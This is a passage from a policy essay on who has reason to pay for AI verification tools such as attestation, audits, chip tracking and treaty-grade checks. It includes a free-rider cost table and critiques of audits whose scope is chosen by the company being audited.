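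A bank gains little from proof that its AI supplier has no undeclared compute. The bank wants its data to be safe on the machines that process it, and a secret data centre elsewhere doesn't affect that.

A jointly run data centre has the same problem. Companies don't need one in a third country, with inspectors from two rival powers, to run computations on each other's secret data, because they can rent a protected server, as UK AISI and Anthropic did in 2024.

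Tools that a rival government can inspect might even cost a company money. A chipmaker that opened its designs to foreign inspectors would risk giving away what makes its chips better, and its ordinary customers would not pay extra to make up for that risk. IFP concludes that most promising verification technologies are too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone.

### When a useful tool is nobody's business to build

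A tool can also be worth its cost to an industry but not to any single firm. Suppose a tool for checking declared work costs $50 million to develop and is worth $15 million to each of six AI companies. Suppose also that anyone can use it, since outsiders would be unlikely to trust a secret tool. Together the companies would gain $90 million, or $40 million after paying for it.

| Who pays | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Net result for each firm that does not pay |
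|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $50 million | Loses $35 million | Gains $15 million |
| Three firms | $16.7 million | Loses $1.7 million | Gains $15 million |
| Five firms | $10 million | Gains $5 million | Gains $15 million |
| All six firms | $8.3 million | Gains $6.7 million | – |
| One firm, after a government buys $40 million worth | $10 million | Gains $5 million | Gains $15 million |

No firm would build the tool alone. Even if five firms are willing to pay for it, the sixth does better by not paying, and each of the five can reason the same way.

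A consortium can avoid this problem with a contract that takes effect only when all six firms have signed. A firm that refuses then gets nothing, so it has a reason to join. The consortium could instead restrict the tool to members, but outsiders would then find it harder to examine and trust. IFP's proposed AIVEC would be one place to negotiate the contract. The firms would do better to split the cost equally or by revenue than by how much each says the tool is worth to it, because each would have a reason to name a low figure.

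A law could require each firm to use the tool and contribute to its cost. The sums would be the same as when all six pay voluntarily, but no firm could opt out. A legal duty might also make the tool more valuable, since firms that have to prove compliance anyway could spend less on separate checks.

A public purchase can get the tool built even if the companies don't all agree to share the cost. If the government bought $40 million worth of the tool for its own inspectors, a single firm could build it at a profit. If three firms shared the cost, a $20 million purchase would be enough, because each firm would pay $10 million. A government can therefore get more from a limited budget by making its purchase conditional on contributions from the companies.

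Companies sometimes share verification tools without public help. Google Cloud describes open-source software it developed with Apple so that outsiders could inspect the machines running Apple's service. Apple needed computing capacity and Google wanted to sell it, so both had an immediate reason to pay for the software. Six competitors with no contract between them would find it harder to fund shared tools.

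### The main actions, sorted by who has reason to pay

| Action | Who has reason to pay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Offer private AI services with attestation | Profitable now | Buyers with regulated data want them, and the loss of speed is small |
| Protect models that run on customers' machines | Profitable now | This opens sales that would otherwise be impossible |
| Look for flaws in these commercial services | Profitable now | A public failure could cost far more than an audit |
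| Prove which model answered | Profitable if firms act together or the law requires it | Few buyers ask for it, and a common format would make it much easier to check |
| Hire strict independent auditors | Profitable if firms act together or the law requires it | A firm that does this alone pays for bad publicity its rivals avoid |
| Submit secret models to secret tests | Profitable if firms act together or the law requires it | Refusing costs a firm little unless its rivals have agreed |
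| Track exported chips | Profitable if firms act together or the law requires it | Some buyers may prefer a supplier that doesn't track them |
| Develop network taps and re-run samples of work | Needs public or charitable money | The main customer would be a treaty that doesn't exist yet |
| Write open tests and ways to check hidden ones | Needs public or charitable money | Anyone can use the results without paying |
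| Harden chips against the owner of the building | Needs public or charitable money | Few customers expect their supplier to attack its own machines with a laboratory |
| Build a neutral data centre | Needs public or charitable money | It serves governments that distrust each other |
| Search for undeclared compute | Needs public money | Buyers gain little, and much of the work needs government powers |

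Some of these actions are hard to classify. Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for some foreign customers before the law required tracking, perhaps because it expected that requirement. A company can also help with work in the last five rows without paying for all of it, for instance by lending a rack of chips or measuring how often honest re-runs fail to match.

### Checks that flatter the company

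A company that pays for its own verification can choose what the reviewers examine. Google commissioned NCC Group's review, which did not cover the AMD-based confidential computing platform the service runs on or the phone apps that send it data, though a user might well worry about both. Fifteen of the 100 person-days went into the public summary. Anderson and colleagues state these limits, but a customer who sees only that an independent firm reviewed the service will not learn of them.

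An impressive check may also turn out not to work. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promised that outsiders would be able to audit the system, which depended partly on public logs of the approved software. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of these logs and found that 30 had never moved beyond their starting state and the other ten had not been set up. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats. It does suggest that an announced check can fail for some time before anyone notices.

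The conditions a guarantee depends on are also easy to miss. In a separate review of the WhatsApp system, NCC Group (2025) found attacks on individual users infeasible, but only by assuming that Meta does not collude with an outside company such as Fastly or Cloudflare.

Marketing makes this worse. The cloud company CoreWeave said in October 2026 that security "cannot rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior". But one of the six protections it announced is a promise not to train models on customers' data, and it had not yet introduced another, which would protect data during processing.

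If buyers can't tell a strong check from a weak one, the weak one will sell just as well and cost less to provide. Competition could then reward the companies that verify least. The best remedy is for someone other than the supplier to choose which claims are checked and how much the check covers. A group of hospitals could write one list of claims and ask every AI company to prove them. Auditors could also list everything they did not examine on the first page of their reports.

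Commercial auditors sometimes publish serious flaws in a client's system. Trail of Bits did so for Meta, which fixed the flaws before launch. But a company that commissions even a very good privacy audit can still choose never to commission one of its training runs or total compute.

### Can commercial tools be upgraded later?

One argument for leaving most of the work to the market is that commercial tools keep improving. Companies that sell private AI services already have trained staff and working equipment, and could strengthen both if there were a treaty.

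Apple provides the best evidence for this view. When it moved part of its service to Google's data centres, it added safeguards beyond confidential computing. It keeps a record of all the hardware involved, and can add entries but not change old ones. For parts that could leak users' data, it requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's chip should not be enough to fake a report. A treaty would need similar safeguards, and Apple built these for commercial reasons. Google also plans to let outside experts inspect its attestation evidence.

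Such upgrades have limits. Companies can replace software in weeks, but new security features in chips take years to reach most data centres. Apple also keeps complete control over which software its devices will trust, as its customers expect. A rival government would want a say in which software is trusted, and that would require changing the service's basic design.

Private services may make some later checks harder. A Verifier can check a sample of past work by recomputation only if the operator has kept the requests and replies, and Apple's system keeps nothing once it has answered a request. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes a possible solution, in which customers keep the records in their own storage or hold the only keys to them. The Verifier could then ask customers for permission to check a few records, but some would refuse, so the sample would no longer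 be random.

Companies can keep the option to upgrade at little cost if they plan early. They could leave room for a tap where the cables enter a new data centre, and design private services to produce a cryptographic commitment for each request while the customer keeps the data. Governments, which buy a lot of AI, could ask for both in their next contracts. A department that held its own records and keys could let a Verifier check the records later without asking the supplier to break a promise to anyone else.
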